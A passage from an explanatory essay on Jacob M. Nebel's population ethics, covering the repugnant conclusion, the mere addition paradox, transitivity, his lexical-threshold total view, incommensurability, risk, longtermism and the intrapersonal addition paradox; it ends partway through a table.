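# Jacob M. Nebel on population ethics and the adding up of well-being

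## Nebel's work and the problem of the repugnant conclusion

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Many of its questions come from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who showed in the 1980s that a few plausible principles about such comparisons lead to a conclusion most people reject. Jacob M. Nebel, a philosopher at Princeton University, has worked on that problem since he was a student. In much of his writing, he asks how the well-being of different people combines into the value of an outcome, and in some of it he asks whether well-being can be added up at all.

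Nebel earned his first degree at Princeton in 2013, a BPhil (a graduate degree in philosophy) at Oxford in 2015 and a doctorate at New York University in 2019, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Parfit Memorial Lecture 2025* (2025). Parfit supervised the BPhil thesis, which Nebel later drew on for a chapter, *Totalism without Repugnance* (2022). He taught at the University of Southern California before returning to Princeton. *The Sum of Well-Being* (2023), his paper in the journal *Mind*, already lists Princeton as his address. On 16 June 2025 he gave the Parfit Memorial Lecture in Oxford, on the idea that we have reason not to create miserable people but no matching reason to create happy ones.

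The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that published much of the academic work on longtermism before it closed in July 2025, co-hosted that lecture. Its closing list of publications includes only one paper by Nebel, *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* (2021), written with H. Orri Stefánsson. They argue that a reasonable-looking aversion to small inequalities commits leading theories of distribution to an extreme aversion to large ones, even when half the population would gain enormously. In the abstract for his lecture *Should welfare equality be a global priority?* (PhilEvents, 2021), Stefánsson applies this to a generation that could give up a little so that a far-future one gains a great deal.

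### The total view

The total view, or totalism, ranks distributions of well-being by their sums, so one distribution is better than another exactly when its total is larger. Many philosophers reject this view because it seems to entail the repugnant conclusion that, for any number of excellent lives, some number of lives barely worth living would be better. Nebel calls a life barely worth living "mediocre". Parfit compared the sum of happiness in a population of such lives to the milk in a vast heap of bottles that hold one drop each.

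The entailment depends on the Archimedean property of the real numbers. For any positive numbers *x* and *y*, however small *x* is, there is a whole number *n* such that *nx* > *y*. If an excellent life has a well-being of 100 and a mediocre one has 1, ten billion excellent lives sum to one trillion, and more than a trillion mediocre lives have a greater total. Nebel points out that totalism by itself does not require well-being to have this structure, and his own version of the total view starts from this observation.

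The total view also has attractions. One is separability, which means that how two populations compare does not depend on people who are unaffected by the choice between them. We do not ask how many people live on distant planets, or how happy they are, before deciding whether to have a child or build a hospital. On the total view we do not need to, because those people add the same amount to both totals. The average view, which ranks populations by their average well-being, lacks this feature. A new person with a well-being level of 50 raises the average if everyone else in the universe is at 10 and lowers it if they are at 90.

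Another, more contested property is completeness, which requires that of any two things, one is at least as good as the other. A total view that uses a single numerical scale satisfies it because any two numbers can be compared. Philosophers who deny completeness think that some pairs of outcomes are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

### The mere addition paradox

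If the repugnant conclusion followed only from totalism, the obvious response would be to drop totalism. Parfit's mere addition paradox reaches it without that premise. The version in Nebel's *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* (2019) uses three outcomes:

| Outcome | 10 billion people | 9.99 trillion people | Total | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | do not exist | 1 trillion | 100 |
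| A+ | 111 | 1 | 11.1 trillion | 1.11 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 20 trillion | 2 |

Everyone who exists in A is 11 levels better off in A+. The only other difference is that A+ contains a very large group of extra people, in a remote corner of the universe, whose lives are worth living. A+ looks better than A, because even if someone doubts that adding such people improves the world, it would be odd if their existence cancelled the benefit to the original ten billion.

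A+ and Z contain exactly the same people. In the move from A+ to Z, the ten billion lose 109 levels each, a total of 1.09 trillion, while the others gain one level each, a total of 9.99 trillion. Z looks better than A+ because total and average well-being are higher, well-being is more equal, and the gains go to the worse off, who are far more numerous.

Transitivity is the principle that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Applied to the earlier steps, it implies that Z is better than A. This is an instance of the repugnant conclusion, and the argument for it does not assume that we should maximise a sum of well-being.

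Avoiding the conclusion requires rejecting some step of the argument, and philosophers have tried rejecting each one. On the average view, A+ is worse than A because average well-being falls from 100 to 1.11. A less drastic response is to call A and A+ incommensurable, but this has two drawbacks. First, in Nebel's version of the case, they must be incommensurable even though A+ gives ten billion people a substantial benefit. Second, anyone who also accepts transitivity and thinks Z is better than A+ cannot say that A is better than Z, because A would then be better than A+. They can still deny that Z is better than A, which avoids the repugnant conclusion as stated, but many people wanted the stronger verdict that A is better.

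Rejecting the step from A+ to Z means preferring A+, the unequal outcome with the smaller total. One reason to do so is that the ten billion lose something that the others' small gains cannot make up for, however many people receive them. Nebel's lexical-threshold view takes this approach, holding that a large enough gain in the important parts of well-being outweighs any loss in the trivial parts.

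Some philosophers who accept the repugnant conclusion, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, suspect that we underrate lives barely worth living. Perhaps the ordinary lives of affluent Westerners are barely worth living, in which case Z is not so bad. Nebel answers with the negative repugnant conclusion, on which, for any number of horrible lives, some number of lives very nearly worth living would be worse. The higher we set the bar for a life worth living, the harder this is to accept. If typical Western lives only just clear the bar, some population of people slightly worse off would be worse than billions of people tortured from birth to death. This seems to me a good reply to anyone who defends Z by raising the bar, though it does not move a totalist who accepts both conclusions.

 

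In the 2019 paper, Nebel writes that he is not happy to accept the repugnant conclusion but has no solution to it. He also gives a second argument for the conclusion, based on risky choices made for one possible person.

### Denying transitivity

The remaining assumption is transitivity, and Larry Temkin argued in 1987 that the mere addition paradox is evidence against it. On his suggestion, Z may be better than A+, and A+ better than A, while A is still better than Z. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) observe that such claims sound contradictory in ordinary speech. We can't say, for example, that the soup is better than the salad, and the salad better than the dessert, but the soup no better than the dessert. Temkin's response to this sort of point is that some important evaluative relation may not be transitive, whatever the English word "better" requires.

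The main evidence for such a relation comes from what Temkin calls spectrum arguments, which he and Stuart Rachels developed. One sequence begins with a year of excruciating agony. Two years of very slightly milder pain seem worse, and four years of pain slightly milder again seem worse still. After 25 doublings, the sequence reaches about 33.5 million years of something like a hangnail. Each item seems worse than the one before, yet to many people the year of agony seems worse than the millions of years of hangnail pain. A parallel sequence runs from a year of ecstasy to millions of years of mild pleasure. Nebel calls people who accept all of these judgments "cyclists" because, on their view, betterness can run in a circle.

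His reply, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (2018), grew out of a paper he wrote as a Princeton undergraduate. The original sequences contain only bad experiences or only good ones, but Nebel combines the two. He adds three years of ecstasy to every item in the pain sequence and supposes that this is just enough to make the first item neutral overall (anyone who disagrees can change the number). The pairwise judgments seem as compelling as before. But an item a few steps along, with eight years of terrible pain and three of ecstasy, is plainly bad. According to what Nebel calls the badness principle, if *x* is bad and *y* is worse than *x*, then *y* is bad too. Every later item must therefore be bad, including the hangnail with its three years of ecstasy. Yet the cyclist thinks the neutral first item is worse than that one, so the first item must be both neutral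 and bad, a contradiction that Nebel derives without assuming transitivity.

The version Nebel finds most compelling starts with about 100 million years of mild pleasure plus one year of agony. At each step the pleasure becomes more intense and lasts half as long, while the pain becomes milder and lasts twice as long. The sequence ends with three years of ecstasy and 33.5 million years of mild pain. Each item seems worse than the one before, yet the last seems better than the first. Given the badness principle and its counterpart for goodness, a cycle cannot contain both good and bad items. Those who reject transitivity because of such cycles must therefore give up those principles or say that nothing is good or bad at all.

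Temkin questions the principles by suggesting that "hairy" and "hairier" have different criteria, so that a head with a large bald spot could be hairier than a hairy head without being hairy itself. Nebel finds this hard to believe, since whatever makes one head hairier than another should also bear on whether a head is hairy.

A cyclist can do better by making value depend on a point of reference. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) contrasts the view that an outcome's value depends only on its internal features with an "Essentially Comparative View", on which the factors relevant to its value can change with the alternatives. If the standard shifts along the sequence, an item can be good from one standpoint and not from another, while the principles hold within each standpoint. Nebel replies with a case in which the standpoint is fixed: we are deciding whether to create someone, and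 the items are the lives she might have. The same pairwise judgments still seem right, so the cycle returns.

A cyclist should then question the principles again. If "good" means better than a neutral benchmark, such as no life at all, then the goodness principle is just transitivity with the benchmark as the third term. Nebel's best defence is that the principle has independent support, because it is irrational to want *x*, prefer *y* to *x*, and yet not want *y*. A thoroughgoing cyclist may deny this too, but that is a much larger concession than the original examples seemed to require.

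The reply does not directly apply to the cycle in the mere addition paradox, since A, A+ and Z contain only lives worth living and a cyclist can call all three good. Separability would extend the reply to this cycle, because it implies that adding the same people to each outcome leaves the comparisons unchanged. If we add just enough miserable people to each outcome to make A neutral, then A+ and Z must be neutral too, even though A+ is better than A and Z is better than A+. This extension is an inference from Nebel's paper, and a cyclist who rejects separability can reject it.

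Nebel is less sure where the spectrum arguments go wrong. He tentatively suggests that they resemble the sorites paradox, in which one more dollar never seems to make a poor person rich. Similarly, a small loss of intensity never seems to outweigh a doubling of duration, but the small losses add up.

### The longtermist argument

The value of additional lives matters a great deal to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, when we decide what to do now. Its best-known defence is Greaves and MacAskill's *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), which became a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley summarise the core argument in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. An astronomical number of people could exist in the future, and the expected number is enormous even on conservative estimates.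 What happens to them matters as much as what happens now. So even a slight effect on whether they exist or how their lives go may outweigh everything else we do.

Reducing the risk of human extinction is the standard example. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten trillion people will live after us if we avoid extinction. Cutting the risk by one in a thousand then adds ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. To get from that figure to an overriding moral priority, the argument in this form relies on three assumptions about value:

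1. Adding happy people makes things better. If their existence is merely neutral, their absence is no loss of this kind.
2. This value grows with their number without limit. If extra lives count for less and less, and their combined value has a ceiling, then multiplying the population by a thousand may add very little.
3. Well-being can be summed on one scale, so that a small chance of many future lives can be weighed against benefits to people alive today.

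Together these come close to implying the repugnant conclusion, but a longtermist does not have to accept it. The extinction argument compares many good lives with fewer good lives, so it does not require that enough mediocre lives outweigh excellent ones.

Weaker forms of longtermism require fewer assumptions about how well-being adds up. Greaves and MacAskill also consider ways of improving the future that leave its population roughly the same size. Someone who thinks that creating happy people is neutral can still care whether billions of future people live well or badly, although this version needs some way of adding up benefits across them. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, which leaves open how far investment in the far future should go. If longtermism is only the claim that the long-term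 future is a key moral priority, as the 2025 volume defines it, the value of extra lives could have an upper limit, provided the limit is high enough that the future can still add a great deal of value.

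## A total view that avoids the repugnant conclusion

In *Totalism without Repugnance*, Nebel keeps the claim that more well-being is better but gives up the single numerical scale that leads the total view to the repugnant conclusion. He calls the result speculative and leaves open which things make a life worth living.

### The oyster-like life

The proposal starts from a puzzle about one person. In 1927 the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart imagined a life of a million years, rich throughout in knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure. He compared it with an "oyster-like" life that has very little consciousness, slightly more pleasure than pain, and no capacity for virtue or love. McTaggart thought the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough. He was right if each year of that life adds the same positive amount to its total value.

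Nebel finds it hard to believe that each extra year of mild pleasure adds less than the one before, so that the value of the oyster-like life never rises above some ceiling. A creature that never gets bored and remembers nothing should get as much from the second half of its life as from the first. Applied to populations, this kind of diminishing value would make the value of a new life depend on how many other people exist, which violates separability.

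He suggests instead that well-being has several dimensions. The simplest version has two, which he calls the important and the trivial, using labels from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. The important dimension might include friendship, knowledge and virtue, and the trivial one only mild sensory pleasures. A mediocre life could be worth (0, 1) and an excellent life (2, 0). We add up each dimension separately, so a population of three excellent lives and four mediocre ones totals (6, 4). Nebel regards the view as a form of totalism because it still ranks populations by their sums.

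It also needs a rule for comparing the sums. A plain lexical ordering compares the important totals first and uses the trivial totals only to break ties. This blocks the repugnant conclusion. It also blocks the negative repugnant conclusion, provided that horrible lives are bad in the important dimension and lives nearly worth living are bad only in the trivial one. But the ordering is too extreme, because it makes one excellent life better than any number of mediocre lives and lets the slightest gain to a person in the important dimension make up for any loss in the trivial dimension.

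### Giving up completeness

The extreme claim is that excellent lives are what Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz call *strongly superior* to mediocre lives, meaning that any number of excellent lives, even one, is better than any number of mediocre lives. A more moderate claim is that excellent lives are *weakly superior*, meaning that some number of them is better than any number of mediocre lives. Most people who want to avoid the repugnant conclusion would like weak superiority without strong superiority.

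Karsten Klint Jensen showed in 2008 that separability, transitivity and completeness together rule this out. In his version of the argument, Nebel supposes that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre ones, but that a single excellent life is not better than a million mediocre ones.

1. By completeness, a million mediocre lives are at least as good as one excellent life.
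2. By separability, we can add a million mediocre lives to both sides. Two million mediocre lives are at least as good as a million mediocre lives plus one excellent life.
3. By separability again, we can add one excellent life to both sides of the first comparison. A million mediocre lives plus one excellent life are at least as good as two excellent lives.
4. By transitivity, two million mediocre lives are at least as good as two excellent lives.

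Repeating these steps implies that ten quadrillion mediocre lives are at least as good as ten billion excellent ones, which contradicts the starting point. The argument doesn't depend on these particular numbers.

Nebel drops completeness because he treats transitivity as beyond question and a total view can hardly do without separability. Some populations are then incommensurable. He compares them to the Beatles albums *Revolver* and *Rubber Soul*, neither of which seems better. If the two were equally good, adding one great song to *Revolver* would make it better than *Rubber Soul*, but it need not.

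Dropping completeness still leaves some extreme consequences. A similar proof shows that if some number of excellent lives is not worse than any number of mediocre lives, then even one excellent life is not worse than any number of mediocre lives. Nebel thinks we can accept this. Suppose we can either spare a prisoner a few hours of torture or relieve a vast number of mild headaches. Perhaps either choice is permissible, but if we could spare the prisoner a year of torture, it would be wrong to relieve the headaches instead.

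### The two thresholds

The lexical-threshold view turns these judgments into a rule. Let *g* be the amount by which population X exceeds population Y in important goods, and let *h* be the amount by which Y exceeds X in trivial goods. X is at least as good as Y if and only if one of these conditions holds:

- *g* > Δ
- *g* ≥ 0 and *h* ≤ 0
- *g* ≥ 0, *h* > 0 and *g*/*h* > Δ/δ

The threshold Δ is how large an important gain must be to outweigh any trivial loss, however large. The threshold δ determines how much trivial loss a smaller important gain can outweigh. Without δ, an important gain below Δ could not outweigh even the smallest trivial loss, so one excellent life would not be better than one short oyster-like life.

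Suppose, for illustration, that Δ is 10 and δ is 1,000. An important gain of up to 10 then outweighs a trivial loss less than 100 times its size. With excellent lives at (2, 0) and mediocre lives at (0, 1), the results are:

| Excellent lives | Sum | Better than | Incommensurable with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 0) | up to 199 mediocre lives | 200 or more |
| 3 | (6, 0) | up to 599 | 600 or more |
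| 5 | (10, 0) | up to 999 | 1,000 or more |
| 6 | (12, 0) | any number | none |

So one excellent life is better than 100 mediocre lives and incommensurable with 500, while six excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre ones. Since the rule depends only on differences between sums, adding the same people to both sides doesn't change the comparison, so separability holds. Transitivity also holds. But the change from five excellent lives to six is abrupt.

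### Small steps and small amounts

A critic can make a similar complaint about the quality of lives, using a long sequence of lives, each only slightly worse than the one before, that runs from excellent to mediocre. If excellent lives are weakly superior to mediocre ones, it seems that some life in the sequence must be weakly superior to the next, which is hard to believe when the two are so alike.

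Nebel replies that this argument assumes completeness. Without that assumption, no life in the sequence has to be weakly superior to the next. He admits, however, that at some point in the sequence, no number of the slightly worse lives would be better than even one life of the kind just before them. He explains this by saying that the thresholds are vague, as is the line between lives with important goods and lives without them. By classical logic, any such sequence must also contain an excellent life followed by one that is not excellent. That sounds absurd too, and Nebel thinks the break in his own theory is not much worse.

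He adds that the ordinary total view has a sharp break too. In a sequence of lives that each contain a nanosecond less of mild pleasure, some life is worth living and the next is not, so any number of the first is better than any number of the second. The parallel is imperfect, because adding lives slightly below zero makes things worse, so it is no surprise that no number of them outweighs a life slightly above zero. On the lexical-threshold view, the lives on either side of the break can both be good, and each extra life below it makes things better, yet no number of them outweighs a life above it.

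Another worry is that important goods might come in tiny amounts. If a life could be worth (0.001, 0), then slightly more than 20 trillion such lives would be better than ten billion lives at (2, 0), which is a new form of the repugnant conclusion. Nebel has two answers, both of which depend on what makes life worth living. Some important goods may be all or nothing, such as whether a life is autonomous or meaningful. Others may require several things together. James Griffin's list includes satisfying relationships, the appreciation of great beauty and the chance to accomplish something, and a life with all of these is already quite good. Hedonists who give no pleasure or pain lexical priority cannot use either answer.

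These replies make the sequence problem harder. If important goods can shrink gradually towards zero, the sequence is smooth, but vast numbers of barely good lives outweigh fewer excellent ones. If they cannot, the sequence contains a real drop, which makes it harder to explain by appealing to vagueness.

### Huemer's objection from risk

Nebel considers risk the most serious problem for lexical views. Michael Huemer asked in 2010 what such views recommend when an important gain is uncertain. Suppose one charity will certainly give lollipops to millions of people, while another has some probability *p* of freeing enslaved children, a gain above Δ. If *p* is 1, we should support the second charity however many people would get lollipops. But how low can *p* go before this stops being true?

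If any probability above zero is enough, we should devote our resources to projects with almost no chance of success. If only certainty is enough, the lexical view never applies in practice. A cut-off in between leads to a paradox. Two important charities, A and B, might each fall just below the cut-off but exceed it together. Then we should not give to A and should not give to B, yet we should give to both.

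Nebel proposes calculating the expected value of each dimension separately and applying the lexical-threshold view to the results. Suppose success is worth (40, 0) and Δ is still 10. At a probability of 0.3, the expected important gain is 12, which exceeds Δ, so we must support the important charity. At 0.2, it is 8, which outweighs any amount of trivial good below 800 units. If the lollipops are worth more than that, we may support either charity. We are never required to choose the lollipops, because they bring less of the important good.

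If A and B each have an expected gain of 8, together they have 16. Nebel accepts that we ought to give to both, although we have no separate obligation to give to either one. Someone who passes over A already acts wrongly, but may do no further wrong by passing over B as well. He compares this to promising a parent that you will give two cookies to their two children. Once you have broken the promise by eating one cookie, eating the other may be no further wrong. The formula permits more than this if the donor can split the money. Giving half to A and half to the lollipop charity is not worse than giving to both A and B, provided there are enough lollipops, so only spending everything on lollipops is forbidden.

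Choices made one at a time are more troubling. In the worked example, we are permitted to replace one excellent life with 500 mediocre ones. But doing this six times replaces six excellent lives with 3,000 mediocre ones, which is worse. Nebel accepts that individually permissible steps can add up to a mistake. He cites Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who takes $10,000 for each negligible increase in pain and ends up in agony.

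The view also permits us to support the important charity at any probability above zero, however many people the alternative would help. Nebel concedes that this looks too permissive. He replies that trivial benefits in real life usually carry some chance of important ones, and that tiny probabilities cause trouble for every theory that maximises expected value. The view also violates Minimal Prudence, a principle about risky choices for one person that he finds very hard to reject.

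### Doubts about incommensurability

In a footnote to the chapter, Nebel writes that he has since developed "serious doubts" about whether incommensurability is possible. His reasons are in *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022), which defends a form of completeness for every comparative expression in natural language. On this view, if two things can be assessed for goodness, beauty or health at all, one is at least as good, beautiful or healthy as the other.

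Part of their evidence comes from inferences we make without hesitation, such as from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" to "Kyle's paper is better." This inference would be a mistake if the papers could be incomparable, but it doesn't sound like one.

Their other main argument uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, which implies that anything good is better than anything that is not good. Suppose that a career as a clarinettist is incomparable with a career as a lawyer, and remains so if the clarinettist earns $10 more a year. The same should be true at every point on the clarinettist's salary scale, for some legal career or other. At some point on that scale, a good clarinet career pays $10 a year more than one that is not good, and some legal career is incomparable with both. If the legal career is good, it is better than the lower-paid clarinet career. If it is not good,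 the higher-paid clarinet career is better than it. So it cannot be incomparable with both.

The lexical-threshold view violates this principle if a "good" life is one that is better than a neutral life at (0, 0). With the same thresholds as before, a life at (0, 1) is good. A life at (2, −500), which combines something important with a great deal of minor discomfort, is incommensurable with a neutral life and so is not good, yet the view does not rank the life at (0, 1) above it.

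Dorr and colleagues explain apparent incomparability as vagueness. We may say that a man with thinning hair is not bald but not *not* bald either, meaning only that he is a borderline case. When neither of two careers seems better than the other, this may likewise be a borderline case of "better".

This explanation does not rescue the moderate position that Nebel wanted. Jensen's argument applies to any complete ranking we get by making "better" precise in a way that satisfies separability and transitivity. On each such ranking, either one excellent life is better than any number of mediocre lives, or the repugnant conclusion is true. It may be vague which of these holds, but there is no complete, precise ranking on which ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre lives and one excellent life is not.

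The linguistic argument is open to challenge. Carlson and Risberg's *In defense of value incomparability* (2025) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of incomparable values. Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that ethicists could adopt a technical notion of betterness that allows incomparability. Dorr and colleagues answer that this would at most avoid a different repugnant conclusion, stated in the technical vocabulary, and not the original one. But they grant that relations with incomparability may still matter to theory. In a companion paper, they acknowledge that opponents may treat the controversial consequences of their principle as further reasons to reject it. One such consequence is that there is almost always a unique thing we ought to do.

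### Cat and Dana

Nebel also uses incommensurability to argue against the person-affecting restriction, which says that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. *A fission problem for person-affecting views* explains that this restriction often underlies the reply that we need not count future lives that would exist only if we prevent a catastrophe. Most objections to the restriction involve outcomes in which different people exist, but Nebel (2019), in *A fixed-population problem for the person-affecting restriction*, finds a problem even when the same people exist whatever we do.

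Cat and Dana are identical twins. Suppose that the lives of a great philosopher and a great artist are incommensurable, and that asthma makes either life slightly worse without making the two comparable.

| Outcome | Cat | Dana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | philosopher with asthma | artist with asthma |
| C′ | artist with asthma | philosopher with asthma |
| D | artist without asthma | philosopher without asthma |

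C and C′ are equally good because they contain the same levels of well-being and differ only in who has which. D is better than C′ because it is better for both twins, so by transitivity D is better than C. But D is not better than C for either twin, because each twin's life in D is incommensurable with their life in C. If these premises are true, the restriction is false.

Nebel thinks the least implausible way to save the restriction is to deny that C and C′ are equally good, although this means giving up a weak requirement of impartiality. In that paper he thought incommensurable levels of well-being probably exist, but he already had reservations. If his later doubts are right, this case does not refute the restriction, though it is still a problem for anyone who accepts both the restriction and incommensurability.

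A similar case can be used against incommensurability itself. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) compare two lotteries that depend on the same coin toss. In the lexical-threshold example, a life worth (2, 0) and a life worth (0, 500) are incommensurable. The first lottery gives two people one of these lives each, and the coin determines who gets which. The second gives both people a slightly better version of the first life, worth (2, 1), if the coin lands heads, and the life worth (0, 500) if it lands tails.

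The second lottery gives each person a better prospect, so it seems better overall. Yet its possible sums, (4, 2) and (0, 1,000), are both incommensurable with (2, 500), which the first lottery is certain to produce. Nebel's expected-value rule still ranks the second lottery higher, because its expected sum, (2, 501), is better than (2, 500). Tarsney and colleagues think that accepting this ranking is the most natural response for believers in incomparability, but it means rejecting a principle they find very plausible, that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than some possible outcome of the other.

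### What the thresholds imply for extinction risk

Nebel's treatment of risk can be extended to human extinction, which his chapter does not discuss. In the earlier example, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a thousand adds ten billion lives in expectation. If those lives are excellent, at (2, 0), that is an important gain of 20 billion. If ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre ones, as in Nebel's illustration, the gain exceeds Δ, and the cut in risk outweighs any trivial benefit to people alive today, however many of them receive it.

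A cut of one in a million brings an important gain of only 20 million, which may or may not exceed Δ. If the gain does not exceed Δ, it still outweighs small trivial benefits, but we may choose either option when those benefits are large enough. We are never required to choose the trivial benefits.

However, most of the serious alternatives to reducing extinction risk offer benefits that are not trivial. A programme that saves a million excellent lives now has a gain of two million in the important dimension. If nothing trivial is at stake, cutting extinction risk by one in a million is better, whatever the value of Δ, because its total in that dimension is larger. The view uses ordinary addition within the important dimension, so a small chance of an enormous and excellent future can still outweigh the certain rescue of people alive today.

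The quality of future lives makes more difference. If future people would have only mediocre lives, no number of them could make it better to give up an important good now. Losing an important good would make things worse if the loss were greater than Δ, and a smaller loss could at most leave the outcomes incommensurable.

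## Whether being created can be good for a person

Nebel gives his second argument for the repugnant conclusion in *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, which is also the source of Minimal Prudence, the principle that the lexical-threshold view violates. The argument has the same structure as the mere addition paradox, but it starts from risky options for one possible person. It implies neither premise of the earlier paradox, so anyone who rejects those premises still has to answer it. It also does not require measuring well-being in numbers.

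### Sally's prospects

A couple plans to conceive a child by injecting one sperm into one egg. Suppose that only one person, Sally, could come from this pair of cells. If the couple go ahead as planned, she will certainly have a mediocre life, painless but drab. They could also inject some other material along with the sperm, with effects that depend on which of two possible states of the world is the actual one. Nebel compares three prospects, or options described by the outcome they give in each state:

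| Prospect | State 1 (probability *p*) | State 2 (probability 1 − *p*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | wonderful life | Sally never exists |
| A+ | even better life | mediocre life with some discomfort |
| Z | mediocre life | mediocre life |

One prospect is better for Sally than another if a fully rational person who cared only about her interests ought to prefer it for her sake.

Prospect A+ seems better for the person than prospect A. Nebel derives this from the *Probable Addition Principle*. Under this principle, prospect X is better for a person than prospect Y if she would be better off in X in every state where she would exist in Y, and would have a life worth living in X in every other state.

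Z seems better for her than A+ when *p* is small enough. If *p* is one in a googolplex, A+ gives her almost certain discomfort and practically no chance of a wonderful life. *Minimal Prudence*, which Nebel considers beyond serious doubt, generalises this judgment. According to this principle, for any very good life, there are two mediocre lives, one better than the other, and some probability so low that having the better mediocre life for certain is better than any gamble with at most that probability of the very good life and the worse mediocre life otherwise.

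By transitivity, Z is better for Sally than A when *p* is small enough, which means a guaranteed mediocre life is better for her than a tiny chance of a wonderful one. Nebel doesn't find this repugnant, or even obviously false. The problem arises when we apply it to many people at once.

### From one person to populations

Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million is a small enough chance. Take 10<sup>16</sup> (ten quadrillion) possible people and three options. In Fixed, a particular ten billion people are certain to exist, all with wonderful lives. In Lottery, a random draw selects ten billion of the 10<sup>16</sup>, and only they exist, again with wonderful lives. In Everyone, all 10<sup>16</sup> exist with mediocre lives. Nebel compares such options using four principles:

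1. Impartiality: outcomes with the same number of people, all equally well off, are equally good. It therefore makes no difference which ten billion people have the wonderful lives.
2. Rationality: if two options distribute risks and well-being equally, and all their possible outcomes are equally good, then the options are equally good. Lottery is therefore as good as Fixed.
3. Weak Pareto for Equal Risk: if two options distribute risks and well-being equally, and one is better for each person who might exist, then it is better overall. In Lottery, each person has a one-in-a-million chance of a wonderful life, which is worse for them than a certain mediocre life. Everyone is therefore better than Lottery.
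4. Certainty Equivalence: if two options each have a certain outcome, the better option is the one with the better outcome.

It follows that 10<sup>16</sup> mediocre lives are better than ten billion wonderful ones. In general, *n* mediocre lives are better than *k* wonderful lives whenever *n* ≥ *k*/*p*.

The Pareto principle is the most controversial of the four, and Nebel defends it by induction. If only one person might exist, what is better for her seems better overall. Adding one more possible person, who faces the same risks and can never be worse off than anyone else, doesn't seem to change that. Some prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, reject even the one-person case.

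### Nebel's search for a way out

One response adapts Parfit's perfectionism, the view that losing one of the best things in life makes an outcome worse even if it brings a great net benefit. Applied to Sally, this view would imply that any reduction in her chance of a wonderful life is worse for her, however small the chance, which Nebel calls absurd.

His own lexical-threshold view has a milder version of the same flaw. Let a wonderful life be worth (2, 0), the better mediocre life (0, 1) and the worse one (0, 0.5), with the thresholds used earlier. If *p* is one in a hundred, A+ is better for Sally than Z. If *p* is one in a thousand or less, the two are incommensurable. Z is never better, because it has no chance of giving her an important good. Her parents may therefore accept almost certain discomfort for a one-in-a-googolplex chance of a wonderful life.

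Nebel thinks the Probable Addition Principle is the weakest premise. Rejecting it requires denying that a mediocre life is better for Sally than never existing, because otherwise A+ gives her a better outcome than A in every state. Many philosophers do deny this, holding that one outcome can be better for a person than another only if she exists in both, since if she had never existed there would have been nobody for whom that was worse.

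He answers that argument with an example involving a coin toss. Under option C, Sally has a wonderful life if the coin lands heads and never exists if it lands tails. Under option D, she never exists if it lands heads and has a horrible life if it lands tails. C is clearly better for her. But whichever way the coin lands, she exists under only one of the two options, so the argument implies that C can't be better for her.

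A more promising proposal is the *conditional-on-existence view*, which ignores the states in which a person doesn't exist and averages her well-being over the rest. On this view, A is better for Sally than A+ when *p* is small, because she is certain to have a wonderful life if she exists. But the view ranks a certain life at −99 above a 10% chance of a life at −100 and a 90% chance of never existing. Its supporters could limit it to prospects that aren't bad on average, but the restricted view has another problem.

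Suppose two people might exist and four states are equally likely. Under option P, only one of them exists in each state. Each gets 19 in one state and 1 in another, for an average of 10. Under option Q, the person who would have had 19 has 20 instead, and in the states where one person would have had 1, both exist and have 2. Each person therefore exists in three states under Q, with 20, 2 and 2, for an average of 8. The conditional-on-existence view implies that P is better for both people. Yet in every state, the only person who exists under P would have been better off under Q. Combined with the four principles above, the view also implies that P's outcome is worse in every state. Nebel finds it hard to believe that an option with a worse outcome in every state could be better, so he is inclined to reject even the limited version of the view.

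He also argues directly for that principle. Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, illustrates the crucial step with numbers that stand for years of good life. The table adds a row for A:

| Prospect | State 1 (0.01) | State 2 (0.00001) | State 3 (0.98999) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 100 | never exists |
| A′ | 101 | −1 | never exists |
| A+ | 101 | 101 | 1 |

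A′ seems better than A because it adds an extra year at only a very small risk of a slightly bad life. A+ and A′ are the same in state 1. Outside that state, A+ guarantees Sally a life worth living, while A′ gives her a bad life or none, so A+ seems better than A′. By transitivity, A+ is better than A.

Francis objects to ignoring state 1. Under A′, Sally will almost certainly have an excellent life if she exists, while under A+ she will almost certainly have a mediocre one. Someone who thinks existing can't be better than not existing may reasonably doubt that this is an improvement. I find the objection persuasive because state 1 contains nearly all of Sally's chance of existing under A′.

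Nebel calls his argument a paradox rather than a proof because he is unwilling to accept its conclusion but uncomfortable rejecting any of its premises.

### Replacing the weakest premise

Rejecting the Probable Addition Principle may not be enough. Francis replaces it with the *Conditional Value Principle*. Suppose a person has some chance of existing under each of two prospects. If she is certain to have a good life if she exists under the first, and a bad life if she exists under the second, then by this principle the first is better for her. Together with the Pareto principle and the other principles, it implies that any population of good lives is better than any population of bad ones.

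The rest of the argument is a chain of options. "Group" means ten billion people drawn at random from a vast pool, and "all" means the whole pool. The probabilities of the likely states add up to nearly one.

| Option | Likely states | Unlikely states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | group, excellent lives | group, excellent lives |
| 2 | group, slightly better lives | group, slightly bad lives |
| 3 | group, slightly better lives | all, poorer mediocre lives |
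| 4 | group, slightly bad lives | all, better mediocre lives |
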